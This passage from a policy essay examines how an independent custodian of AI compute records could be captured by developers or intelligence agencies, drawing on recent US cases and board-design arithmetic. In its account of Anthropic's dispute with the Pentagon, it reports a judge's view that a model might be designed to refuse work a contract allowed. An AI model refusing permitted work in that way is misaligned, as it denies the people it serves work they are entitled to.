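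In a custodian's log, chip types and hours are usage figures and customers' conversations are content, but file names are harder to place in either category. The "web-mix-v9" in the sample log is only a label, but a year's worth of such labels would show how a company's training data had changed. An agency would certainly ask a court to treat that list as routine business data, and the court might agree.

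The protection of content also depends on who can read it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. But a custodian that checks labels has to read the code. If it keeps a readable copy, an agency can get the code by serving an order on the custodian, without asking the developer or breaking any encryption. Courts disagree about whether people lose their expectation of privacy when a service's terms allow it to look at their files. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that an internet provider's right to look at emails did not end the customer's expectation of privacy. Other courts have held that agreeing to such terms does end it. The custodian can avoid depending on how a court would rule by reading the code on the developer's machines and taking away only the label and the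 reasons for it.

Lu thinks that free-speech law would also limit what the government can order. The government can probably require a company to report facts such as names, dates and quantities of compute, but would have more difficulty requiring an opinion about whether a customer's model could be used maliciously. Lu thinks an order to write software that breaks the company's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because it would force the company to contradict its promises to customers. This argument would help a custodian that had never built a way to decrypt developers' files, but not one that had already built the software for its own reviewers.

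Lu recommends confining reports to objective usage figures, and accepts that regulators would then learn less. A custodian limited to those figures would miss more false labels. Even then, the Fourth Amendment gives little or no protection to foreigners outside the United States, who would be among the customers of every large developer. They would be in much the same position as the Europeans whose payment data Swift copied to its American centre.

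### Keeping access narrow

The best-tested control in these cases is the Treasury's, where an overseer from outside the agency sees each search before anyone can use the results. A custodian could improve on this by running the searches itself, since it would hold far less data than Swift. Five developers that each logged 50,000 research jobs a month would produce three million entries a year, which an ordinary database can search in seconds. The agency would submit a question with its legal basis and receive only the matching entries. Transcripts of customers' conversations would add far more data, which is a reason to leave them with the developers.

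An agency might object that its question is secret because it would reveal whom the agency suspects. The Treasury's overseers deal with this by holding security clearances and working on the Treasury's premises, and a few of the custodian's staff could be cleared for the same purpose. Overseers who work inside an agency for years are at risk of cultural capture, so they should serve fixed terms, and a different body should recheck a sample of their decisions. If there were a hundred searches a month, a yearly sample of 300 would cover a quarter of them and would very probably expose a practice that affected even 1% of searches.

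The custodian needs a written procedure for emergencies, because staff will otherwise improvise one. The procedure might let the custodian release entries at once on a named official's signature, provided that a court approves the release within, say, 48 hours and the agency deletes the entries if the court refuses. Without such a procedure, an urgent release would fail the test for lawful access set out earlier, however good the reason.

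The custodian can at least publish a count of the orders it may not disclose. US law already lets companies report, in broad bands such as 0 to 499, how many national security orders they receive. A band that wide would reveal little about a custodian that received 30 orders a year, so the law establishing the custodian should let it publish exact figures, perhaps after a delay. Developers could then see whether the number of orders had tripled, though not the reason for the increase.

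These measures don't address covert use, which produces no order to count. To detect it, the custodian would have to log every time its staff opened a record and have someone outside the technical team read those logs. It could also plant a few false entries, such as one for an unreleased model that no company is building. If an agency asked a developer about that model, the custodian would know that someone had read its records without permission.

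## Which risk is greater, and when the two reinforce each other

A custodian with a budget of $50 million a year cannot guard against everything. Money spent on a second team to recheck labels can't also pay someone to read the access logs, so the custodian's designers need to know whether developers or intelligence agencies are the greater danger. There is no general answer, because nobody knows how often security capture happens. But designers who know what the custodian will hold and what governments will do with its figures can often tell which danger to deal with first.

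### Comparing the two

| | Industry capture | Security capture |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Researchers have measured favouritism in several comparable bodies | Unknown, since the evidence is a few exposed cases |
| Visibility | Leaves gaps that bills, chip counts or a second reviewer may reveal | Leaves the published figures correct |
| Reversibility | The custodian can correct the record, but nobody can undo a training run | Nobody can be sure that every copy is gone |
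| Whom it harms | The public, and developers that obey the rules | People named in the logs, developers with secrets, and foreign governments that trusted the custodian |

Industry capture looks more common partly because researchers can count it. To measure favouritism, they need a full set of decisions and some way of knowing what each decision should have been. Researchers had such data for Gujarat's pollution audits and came close at the US patent office, but nobody has similar data for intelligence agencies. The public learned from newspapers about Swift and the disputed eavesdropping through UNSCOM, and nobody knows how many similar operations stayed secret.

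Suppose two cases come to light in a decade. If outsiders eventually discover half of all cases, there were about four. If they discover one in twenty, there were about forty. Studying the two known cases more closely would not show which figure is right. The hidden cases may also be different in kind, with fewer people involved who might talk.

The industry figures measure biased decisions, which a body can make without being captured. Patent examiners favoured their future employers, but to call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that law firms had deliberately shifted the office's policy. Researchers also tend to study fields with good data. Comparing Gujarat's 29% rate of false readings with a short list of spying scandals therefore doesn't show that developers are the greater threat.

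Developers have more opportunities than agencies. If five of them report every two weeks, the custodian handles 130 reports a year. If it has an independent 1% chance of softening each report, it has a 73% chance of softening at least one that year. An agency may go for years without asking for anything improper, but it needs to succeed only once to copy everything the custodian has stored.

A custodian that discovers a false label can reopen the log and correct the figures. It could even make the developer offset the excess by using less compute later. A company that ran at 21% for one quarter under a 15% cap would have to run at 9% the next quarter to average 15%. By then, however, the company would have a model that the cap should have delayed, and could be using it to speed up its research.

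A government can order an agency to delete copied records, as the NSA deleted nearly three years of call records in 2018, but the analysts who read them will remember some of what they saw. How long the damage lasts depends on the information. A research schedule is probably out of date within a year or two, while a customer's conversation with a model about an illness or a political plan could hurt that person decades later.

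Industry capture mostly does a little harm to many people, but it harms rival developers more. A company that keeps to a 15% limit while its competitor secretly runs at 21% will fall behind, and it may start cheating too. Security capture can seriously harm a few people, such as a researcher whom a foreign service tries to recruit after copying a log. It can also weaken oversight of the industry, because governments that stop trusting an international custodian may stop sending it records.

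The greater danger therefore depends on what the custodian holds and what rests on its figures. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| | Figures feed national statistics | Figures decide whether a company has broken a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian holds totals only | Both risks are small | Industry capture is the greater risk |
| Custodian holds names, code and transcripts | Security capture is the greater risk | Both risks are large |

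Both risks would be greatest for a custodian that took over the full logs in Dean and Larsen's format and used them to enforce a cap. If the custodian left the code and transcripts with the developers, agencies would have less to take from it, but the developers would control more of the evidence.

### Remedies that make the other risk worse

Fuller records are harder to falsify but also more tempting to an agency, and some fields increase the temptation more than they help prevent falsification. Chip types and hours help a custodian find a missing cluster and would interest a spy only moderately. A spy would be much more interested in names, which do little to show whether a label is right. The custodian could replace "mchen" in the sample log with a code such as R-417, which would still show that one person had run forty linked jobs. An agency that wanted the name would usually have to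 ask the developer, who would then know about the request.

File names and code are harder to do without because a reviewer needs them to test a label. If the reviewer reads the code on the developer's machines, it stays away from agencies, but the developer can change it before the reviewer arrives. The custodian could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters that changes if anybody edits the file. The reviewer could then tell whether the file had changed since the developer logged the job. An agency that obtained the fingerprints would learn very little. The fingerprints would not prove that the logged file was the one that ran.

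Developers will want the custodian's staff to keep quiet about everything they see. Under a rule that broad, an employee who warns a developer that an agency has copied the developer's logs commits the same offence as one who sells its training plans to a rival. The rule should keep the contents of the records secret but let staff tell an overseer that somebody has read them. However, if the custodian publicly announced that an agency had asked about a particular job of 96,000 chip-hours, every rival would learn that the job existed. The custodian could instead publish the number of requests and give the details only to the overseer and, where the law allows, to the developer concerned.

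**Government funding.** Public money gives the government leverage over the custodian and may not free it from the developers' influence. A government that wants its AI industry to grow can cut the custodian's budget to protect the industry from embarrassing findings, and an intelligence agency may support the cut for its own reasons.

Remedies for capture by security agencies can likewise increase the risk of capture by developers. A custodian that refuses to hire former intelligence officers will probably depend more on former employees of developers. A custodian that deletes its logs quickly leaves less for an agency to copy, but it also destroys the evidence a second reviewer would need to catch a lenient first reviewer. The custodian could keep the logs long enough for one recheck, perhaps two years, then keep only the totals and fingerprints.

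### When developers and agencies help each other

In joint capture, developers give an agency access or cooperation and receive lenient oversight in return. This differs from the earlier example, in which a custodian sold one favour to a developer and another to an agency, because here the developer and the agency also deal with each other. The developer may never have to ask the custodian for anything.

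Suppose a developer gives a defence agency early access to its models and shares its customer logs. The agency then tells the custodian that auditing the developer's newest cluster would endanger national security. The custodian leaves the cluster out of its records, as the developer wanted, and its managers may sincerely believe that they have protected the country.

The agency's support can lead the custodian to agree to a request from the developer that it would otherwise refuse. In the earlier invented example, the custodian refused because a 70% chance of detection made the expected penalty 28, which exceeded the benefit of 25. If refusing would now also cause trouble with the agency, which the custodian counts as a loss of 5, its gain from agreeing rises to 30 and it agrees. The agency can also make the omission harder to detect. If it classifies the cluster as secret, outsiders can't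 compare the cluster's electricity bills with the log, and the chance of detection might fall to 30% and the expected penalty to 12.

The developer can help the agency in return by staying silent about an improper release. In the earlier example, protecting the records required a 37.5% chance of detection, but only 25% when the developer threatened to punish such a release. If the developer has agreed not to object, the required chance goes back up to 37.5%.

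A developer could easily hide compute in secret government work. Suppose it reports using 15% of its chips for capabilities work and uses another 5% for classified jobs, which the custodian's ordinary reviewers may not open. If the classified jobs also make its models more capable, the true capabilities figure is 20%. A cleared reviewer could check, but the agency that ordered the work might control that reviewer's clearance. The mandate could treat classified jobs as capabilities work until a cleared reviewer from outside that agency had confirmed otherwise, which would give the developer a reason to want them checked.

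By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic who alleges joint capture would need evidence that the developer cooperated with the agency, that the overseer was lenient with the developer, and that the two were connected. A letter from the agency asking for an exemption soon after the developer gave it access would be strong evidence, as would a pattern of the overseer being lenient only with developers that cooperated.

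### The US arrangement in late 2026

The United States has no custodian of compute records, but by late 2026 its intelligence and defence officials were working closely with AI companies, and federal oversight of those companies remained light.

Cooperation between AI developers and security agencies is well documented. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the memorandum as a way to get the best systems to the military and intelligence services while ensuring responsible use and clear accountability. The Intercept sued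 for records of the military's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes the relationship shown in those records as intimate.

The light oversight is also documented. The companies' main federal commitment is the voluntary White House accord, under which they choose their own auditors. But no published evidence shows that they received light oversight in return for helping the military, and Trump's generally hands-off approach to AI could explain it on its own.

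The Super Intelligence Force is the White House task force that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led since October. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) instead describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads.

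Trump said the task force would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, and would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Its membership suggests that joint capture would be easier to arrange, because officials who want things from developers sit with officials who can influence how the government treats those developers. But none of the task force's reported duties involves compute records, and its approach so far does not look especially lenient. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

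The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for safety and capabilities. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

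In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim, though it fits the earlier plan. Other facts about the centre are better established. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, left in July. His predecessor had lasted only days. The AP report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that in November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, which Congress had begun asking about in August. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

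Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions and that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has published an example of an altered finding. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful technology. Others think the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had formally established his task force, had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership for the public's benefit.

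If the critics are right, this would be industry capture through political control. The centre runs on public money rather than developers' fees, but that would not protect its findings from a White House that wanted to please developers. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, and a well-funded centre could find more faults in OpenAI's models. The reports do not show security capture, because neither Kratsios nor Cairncross runs an intelligence agency and nobody has reported that staff released test results improperly.

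The US government treats 16 sectors of the economy, including energy and communications, as critical infrastructure. Each has a lead agency and channels for sharing information about threats. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the president to add AI to the list. In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), ARI argues that AI faces unusual threats, such as the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data, and that a flaw in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it. ARI believes no company can defend against such threats alone, because each can protect only its own systems.

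The designation would make AI companies report cyber incidents to the government. ARI also wants intelligence agencies to assess the risks to the sector and share their conclusions with industry, as far as the law permits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has made a related case for sharing, arguing that AI has no equivalent to cybersecurity's well-established channels for exchanging information.

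Boguslaw (2026) writes in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups want the designation so that companies and federal law enforcement can exchange more information about US citizens. He cites unnamed sources who say its main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics. In an earlier article, he argued that the designation would also let companies influence how agencies judge threats to their business. These are predictions about how officials and companies would use it. ARI calls for incident reports, threat assessments and security standards, and its recommendations do not mention critics or protesters.

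The campaigners give different reasons for the plan. Jessica Maksimov, one of ARI's two authors, told CyberScoop in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) should lead because it already looks after eight sectors and can coordinate across the government. Justice announced the plan in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, arguing that protecting AI should not be left to voluntary corporate measures alone. ARI also wants CISA to audit data centres and help develop enforceable security standards, both of which a company hoping for lenient treatment would have reason to dislike.

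Boguslaw's earlier article also describes a developer sharing information selectively. Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had written to Claude about buying a rifle and having the company's chief executive "in his sights". According to The San Francisco Standard, the company then refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. Anthropic therefore decided which facts the police received, and they could not check its account against the messages. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking, and Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. A threat of that kind is a good reason to call the police, and the policy presumably protects other users' privacy.

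The same thing could happen with compute records if a lead agency accepted them for security purposes. A developer might hand over whatever helped the agency, persuade it to keep the rest of the government out, and then tell the custodian that a second inspection was unnecessary. A law could prevent this by stating that sharing records with a security agency never replaces a report to the custodian.

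The president had not made the designation by late November. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead, and said that space companies had sought similar status without success. But he said a newer programme lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so some developers could enter the system without the designation ARI wants.

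### The company that refused the Pentagon

Developers and security agencies do not always act together, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. The company had worked with the Pentagon since 2024 as a subcontractor of the data firm Palantir, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). In July 2025 it signed its own $200 million contract. It loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

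Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from the court's opinion:

- **January 2026:** Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
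- **6 March:** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pentagon leaders accused the company of trying to "personally control" the military. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court-released emails between Amodei and Emil Michael show them fighting over limits on Claude's use, not over access to it.

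The Pentagon used two legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful because the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

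On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the Pentagon had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, and that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, since it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had already moved (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). Vincent reported that the rest would follow within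 weeks (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that a developer will sometimes refuse a security agency even when refusal is expensive. Developers might therefore resist improper access to compute records, if they hear about it. But Anthropic was defending limits on its own product, and did not have to decide whether to let an agency read a custodian's logs. A developer could fight the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and still let an agency have the logs in return for lenient audits.

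The two sides also kept working together on other matters. Four days after losing in Washington, Anthropic signed the White House accord. Boguslaw reported in September that the company was hiring people for national security sales and trying to win military contracts again.

The Pentagon's response also shows how much refusing can cost. Anthropic's contract alone was worth four times the yearly budget assumed here for a custodian, and Anthropic had many other customers, while a custodian might have none. The government could use the same procurement power against a custodian if it, or a cloud company it depended on, did business with the government.

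Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other developers agree, a clash with one company could make the rest more cooperative, especially as they can compete for the work it lost. Researchers could look for joint capture by comparing how a federal overseer treats Anthropic with how it treats developers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. They would need the overseer's findings on each company, but the Commerce Department's centre has stopped publishing its findings.

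## Boards, removal rules and divided keys

A developer and an intelligence agency that want to trade favours need the custodian's cooperation, so it matters who makes the custodian's decisions. Board members from outside both organisations could refuse, provided they would not lose their seats for it. Encryption can add another obstacle if the board cannot decrypt the records alone, because then even a captured board cannot release them.

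### A third party at the table

The best-known case for giving outsiders a formal role is *Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. A regulator and a firm that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, with the firm admitting its mistakes and the regulator forgiving those the firm puts right. But the same familiarity makes it easy for the regulator to forgive too much. Rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or having one agency oversee several industries are the usual remedies, but they also hinder cooperation.

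Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the close relationship between the regulator and the firm but add a public-interest group. The group would see what the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. A firm that wanted a quiet favour would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator.

The conversations with engineers that most help a custodian's reviewers can also lead to cultural capture. A public-interest member could sit in on some of these conversations without slowing them much. Sharing all the information is harder, because each additional reader of the logs could leak them. To limit that risk, board members could read the records on the custodian's premises and take no copies.

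Public-interest groups can be captured too. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the proposal, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. A developer could pay for a group's research, or an agency could give one group briefings that its rivals don't get. A group may also have its own aims, such as stopping AI development, and so treat every borderline job as a violation.

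Ayres and Braithwaite rely in part on competition between groups, so a group that grows too friendly with the firm should risk losing its place to another. They were also surprised to conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. For example, a reviewer may end up with a better record by overlooking a late entry for a ten-hour job if the developer reports its large jobs promptly and openly. Nobody has tried any of this on compute records.

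### Nine seats

Suppose a custodian has a board of nine. Developers and compute providers choose three members, security agencies choose three, and public-interest groups choose three. A decision requires five votes.

A proposal to leave a cluster out of the record gets only the three industry votes and fails. A proposal to send an agency the names behind large jobs every month gets only the three security votes and also fails. But if the two groups agree to support each other's proposals, both pass by six votes to three.

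Raising the threshold to seven votes would force the six to find one more supporter. It would also let any three members block any decision, so the industry members could stop every inspection the other six wanted. A better rule keeps the threshold at five votes but requires some of those votes to come from the public-interest members.

The number of public-interest members who should have to consent can be calculated. If each of the three independently has a 0.2 chance of having been captured, and captured members vote for improper decisions and against proper ones, the chance that exactly two are captured is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%. The chance that all three are captured is 0.8%. A rule that requires the consent of two therefore fails 10.4% of the time.

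| Public-interest votes required | Improper decision can pass | Captured members can block a proper decision |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Requiring unanimity protects much better against improper decisions than the two-of-three rule, but it lets any captured member block a decision, and there is a 48.8% chance that at least one of the three is captured. The 0.2 probability of capture for each member is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. At 0.4, the chance that captured members could approve an improper decision would be 35.2% under the two-of-three rule and 6.4% under unanimity.

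The board could use different rules for different decisions. It could require all three public-interest members to approve the release of records to an agency, but let any one of them order an inspection. An improper release and a blocked inspection would then each have a 0.8% chance. A captured member could order pointless inspections, which would waste reviewers' time but do limited harm if the findings stayed inside the custodian. A captured member could also block a release, which is more serious, for instance when an agency is chasing a stolen model. The agency should be able to appeal a veto to a court, which could overrule it and give its reasons in writing.

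### Who fills the three seats

These figures greatly understate the risk if one person appoints all three public-interest members. Suppose a president appoints them, and there is a 20% chance that the president wants a compliant board and knows how to pick one. Each member still has a 20% chance of being compliant, but now either all three are compliant or none is, so the unanimity rule fails 20% of the time instead of 0.8%.

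If the chance that the president packs the board is only 10%, and each member otherwise has an independent one-in-nine chance of capture, each member's overall chance of capture is still 0.2. The unanimity rule now fails 10.1% of the time, almost entirely because of packing, which no voting rule can correct for.

Members can also fail together because they share a source of money or information. Three groups that rely on the same donor are not independent. Three members who read the same staff briefing are not independent either, since one misleading paragraph from a developer could persuade them all. Each member should have a small budget to hire their own adviser.

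Board members come closer to the independence assumed in the arithmetic if opposing bodies appoint them. The majority party in the legislature might choose one member, the opposition another, and a panel of judges the third. For an international custodian, governments that distrust each other could choose the members. An appointing body might leave its seat empty to paralyse the board, so each body should have to name a reserve in advance who takes over if the seat stays vacant for, say, 60 days.

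Staggered fixed terms limit how many seats one government can fill. With three seats and six-year terms, one seat opens every two years, so a president who makes every appointment fills two of the three in a four-year term. Limiting that president to one seat would require 12-year terms, long enough that members might well come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. Terms can be shorter if opposed appointers share the appointments. In either case, terms should not be renewable, so that members don't have to please an appointer to stay on, and a replacement for a member who resigns should serve only the rest of that member's term.

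None of this helps if the president can dismiss members at will and fill all three seats on the first day.

### The privacy board that lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the US body that reviewed the bulk telephone programme in 2014, has five seats. One party may hold at most three, and the board needs three members for a quorum.

The first version of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), created in 2004, was part of the president's office. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after White House officials edited the board's report to Congress, and Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency. Two former members later argued that Congress had given members staggered, fixed terms and deleted the wording under which they served at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress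 insulated board from presidential control* (2025). Congress did not expressly forbid the president to remove board members.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the PCLOB's three Democrats. That left one member, Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department in Trump's first term. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May a district judge ruled in their favour. The *Memorandum Opinion* describes the board as independent and nonpartisan.

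The appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July. Its order, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), explains that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials, and that the board's statute has no such language. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit for bodies that decide cases, but the PCLOB only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten also argued that their removal left the board without a quorum and unable to do its work. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument about other agencies and still let removals stand while the cases continued.

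LeBlanc told Just Security that the loss worried Europeans because an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports. But the EU's General Court upheld the agreement in September 2025. PCLOB's *Events and Press* records a meeting between the board and the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, about the board's continuing role in the agreement's safeguards.

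The board kept publishing, and in April 2026 it released a report in favour of Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who said Trump had fired members illegally and that the remaining member now wanted more warrantless spying on Americans. A spokesperson replied that the board produces "professional staff reports" under rules it adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

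The report does not prove that anyone captured Williams. She had already disagreed with the board's majority in 2023, when it recommended that a court approve searches of the collected data for Americans' communications. The board's position changed because members were removed, not because anyone changed their mind. To show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would still need evidence that the president removed the members to change the board's position.

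When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost its quorum, much of its oversight stopped but the surveillance it oversaw continued. If a custodian's board loses its quorum, the mandate should require the custodian to keep counting chips and checking labels, and bar it from releasing anything to an agency without a court order. Nobody could then gain access to the records by emptying the board.

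### What the courts still allow

Clear statutory language would no longer be enough to protect the leaders of many US agencies from removal at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress may not bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for specified causes such as neglect of duty. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such commissions.

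According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, though it did not fully define that power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

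The appeals judges put the PCLOB case on hold when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The case was still open on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the removed members. The PCLOB gives no orders to private companies, so its members can argue that *Slaughter* does not apply to them, but they still have to overcome the lack of any explicit protection against removal in the statute. Four days later, the same court was considering removals from two obscure boards, which would test how far the ruling extends, according to Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

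A federal custodian that ordered developers to open their logs would be acting against private parties, so the president could probably dismiss its board at will. A new body could hardly claim the Federal Reserve's history. Its designers would have several alternatives, each with a drawback:

- **A body that works for Congress.** The *Slaughter* majority accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, serves 15 years, and only Congress can remove that official. A custodian of this kind could hold and analyse records. But since *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so another agency would have to compel developers to report and punish them for lying.
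- **A private non-profit.** The president could not dismiss its board, though the government could end its contract. If officials appointed its board and gave it power over companies, a court might treat it as part of the government anyway. The Supreme Court did so in 2010 with the PCAOB, the audit overseer whose inspection lists KPMG obtained.
- **An international body.** No single president could remove its members, but any government could stop sending it records.

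Congress can also set voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority so that the president's party cannot act alone on a bipartisan board, but warns that the agency might then act slowly or not at all. The Federal Election Commission, for example, has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most decisions take four votes, so its members have often deadlocked along party lines. Such rules also do little if the president can dismiss the minority members and leave their seats empty.

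Other legal systems protect overseers better, though slowly. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting short its data protection commissioner's term when it replaced his office with a new authority, but by then he had been out of the post for more than two years. A custodian's mandate could deal with such delays by automatically freezing releases whenever a board member challenges a dismissal in court.

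### Neutrality rules for data intermediaries

A custodian might also lose its independence if it sold other services, such as consulting to developers or market analysis to agencies, because it would then have a reason to please those customers. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, addresses this problem for data intermediaries, companies that connect data holders with people who want to use the data.

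Under Article 12 of the act, an intermediary must run the service through a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own purposes. Its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys other services from the same group. It must keep a log of its activity and promptly tell companies about unauthorised access to the non-personal data they have shared.

Article 31 requires an intermediary to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU when that would conflict with EU or national law. The intermediary must also tell the data's holder about a foreign authority's request before complying, unless the request serves law enforcement and needs secrecy to succeed. That exception could cover many of the requests that would most worry a developer.

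A compute custodian would probably fall outside the act, which covers services that set up commercial relationships among an open-ended number of parties. Five developers and a few government offices are a closed group. A mandate could still copy the act's rules, which would prevent a custodian from earning side income but don't cover who sits on its board or where its staff hope to work next. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed merging the act into another law and making the scheme for intermediaries voluntary, so each company could choose whether to accept the rules.

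### Splitting the key

Board members and the technicians who run the database can break rules. A threshold key makes some breaches technically difficult, because it is a decryption key split among several holders, and a set number of them must act together to use it. In a three-of-five arrangement, opening a record requires any three of the five holders.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method for dividing a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and forms the expression 7 + 2x + 3x². Each of the five holders receives one of its values for x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The computer then erases the expression.

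Three holders can work backwards to the key, which is the value at x = 0. The gaps between 12, 23 and 40 are 11 and 17, so each gap is 6 larger than the one before. The gap before 12 must therefore be 5, which makes the key 7. Two holders cannot do this, because many expressions of this form pass through 12 and 23. With whole numbers, they could still tell that the key is odd. Real systems avoid this by using remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that two holders learn nothing about the key.

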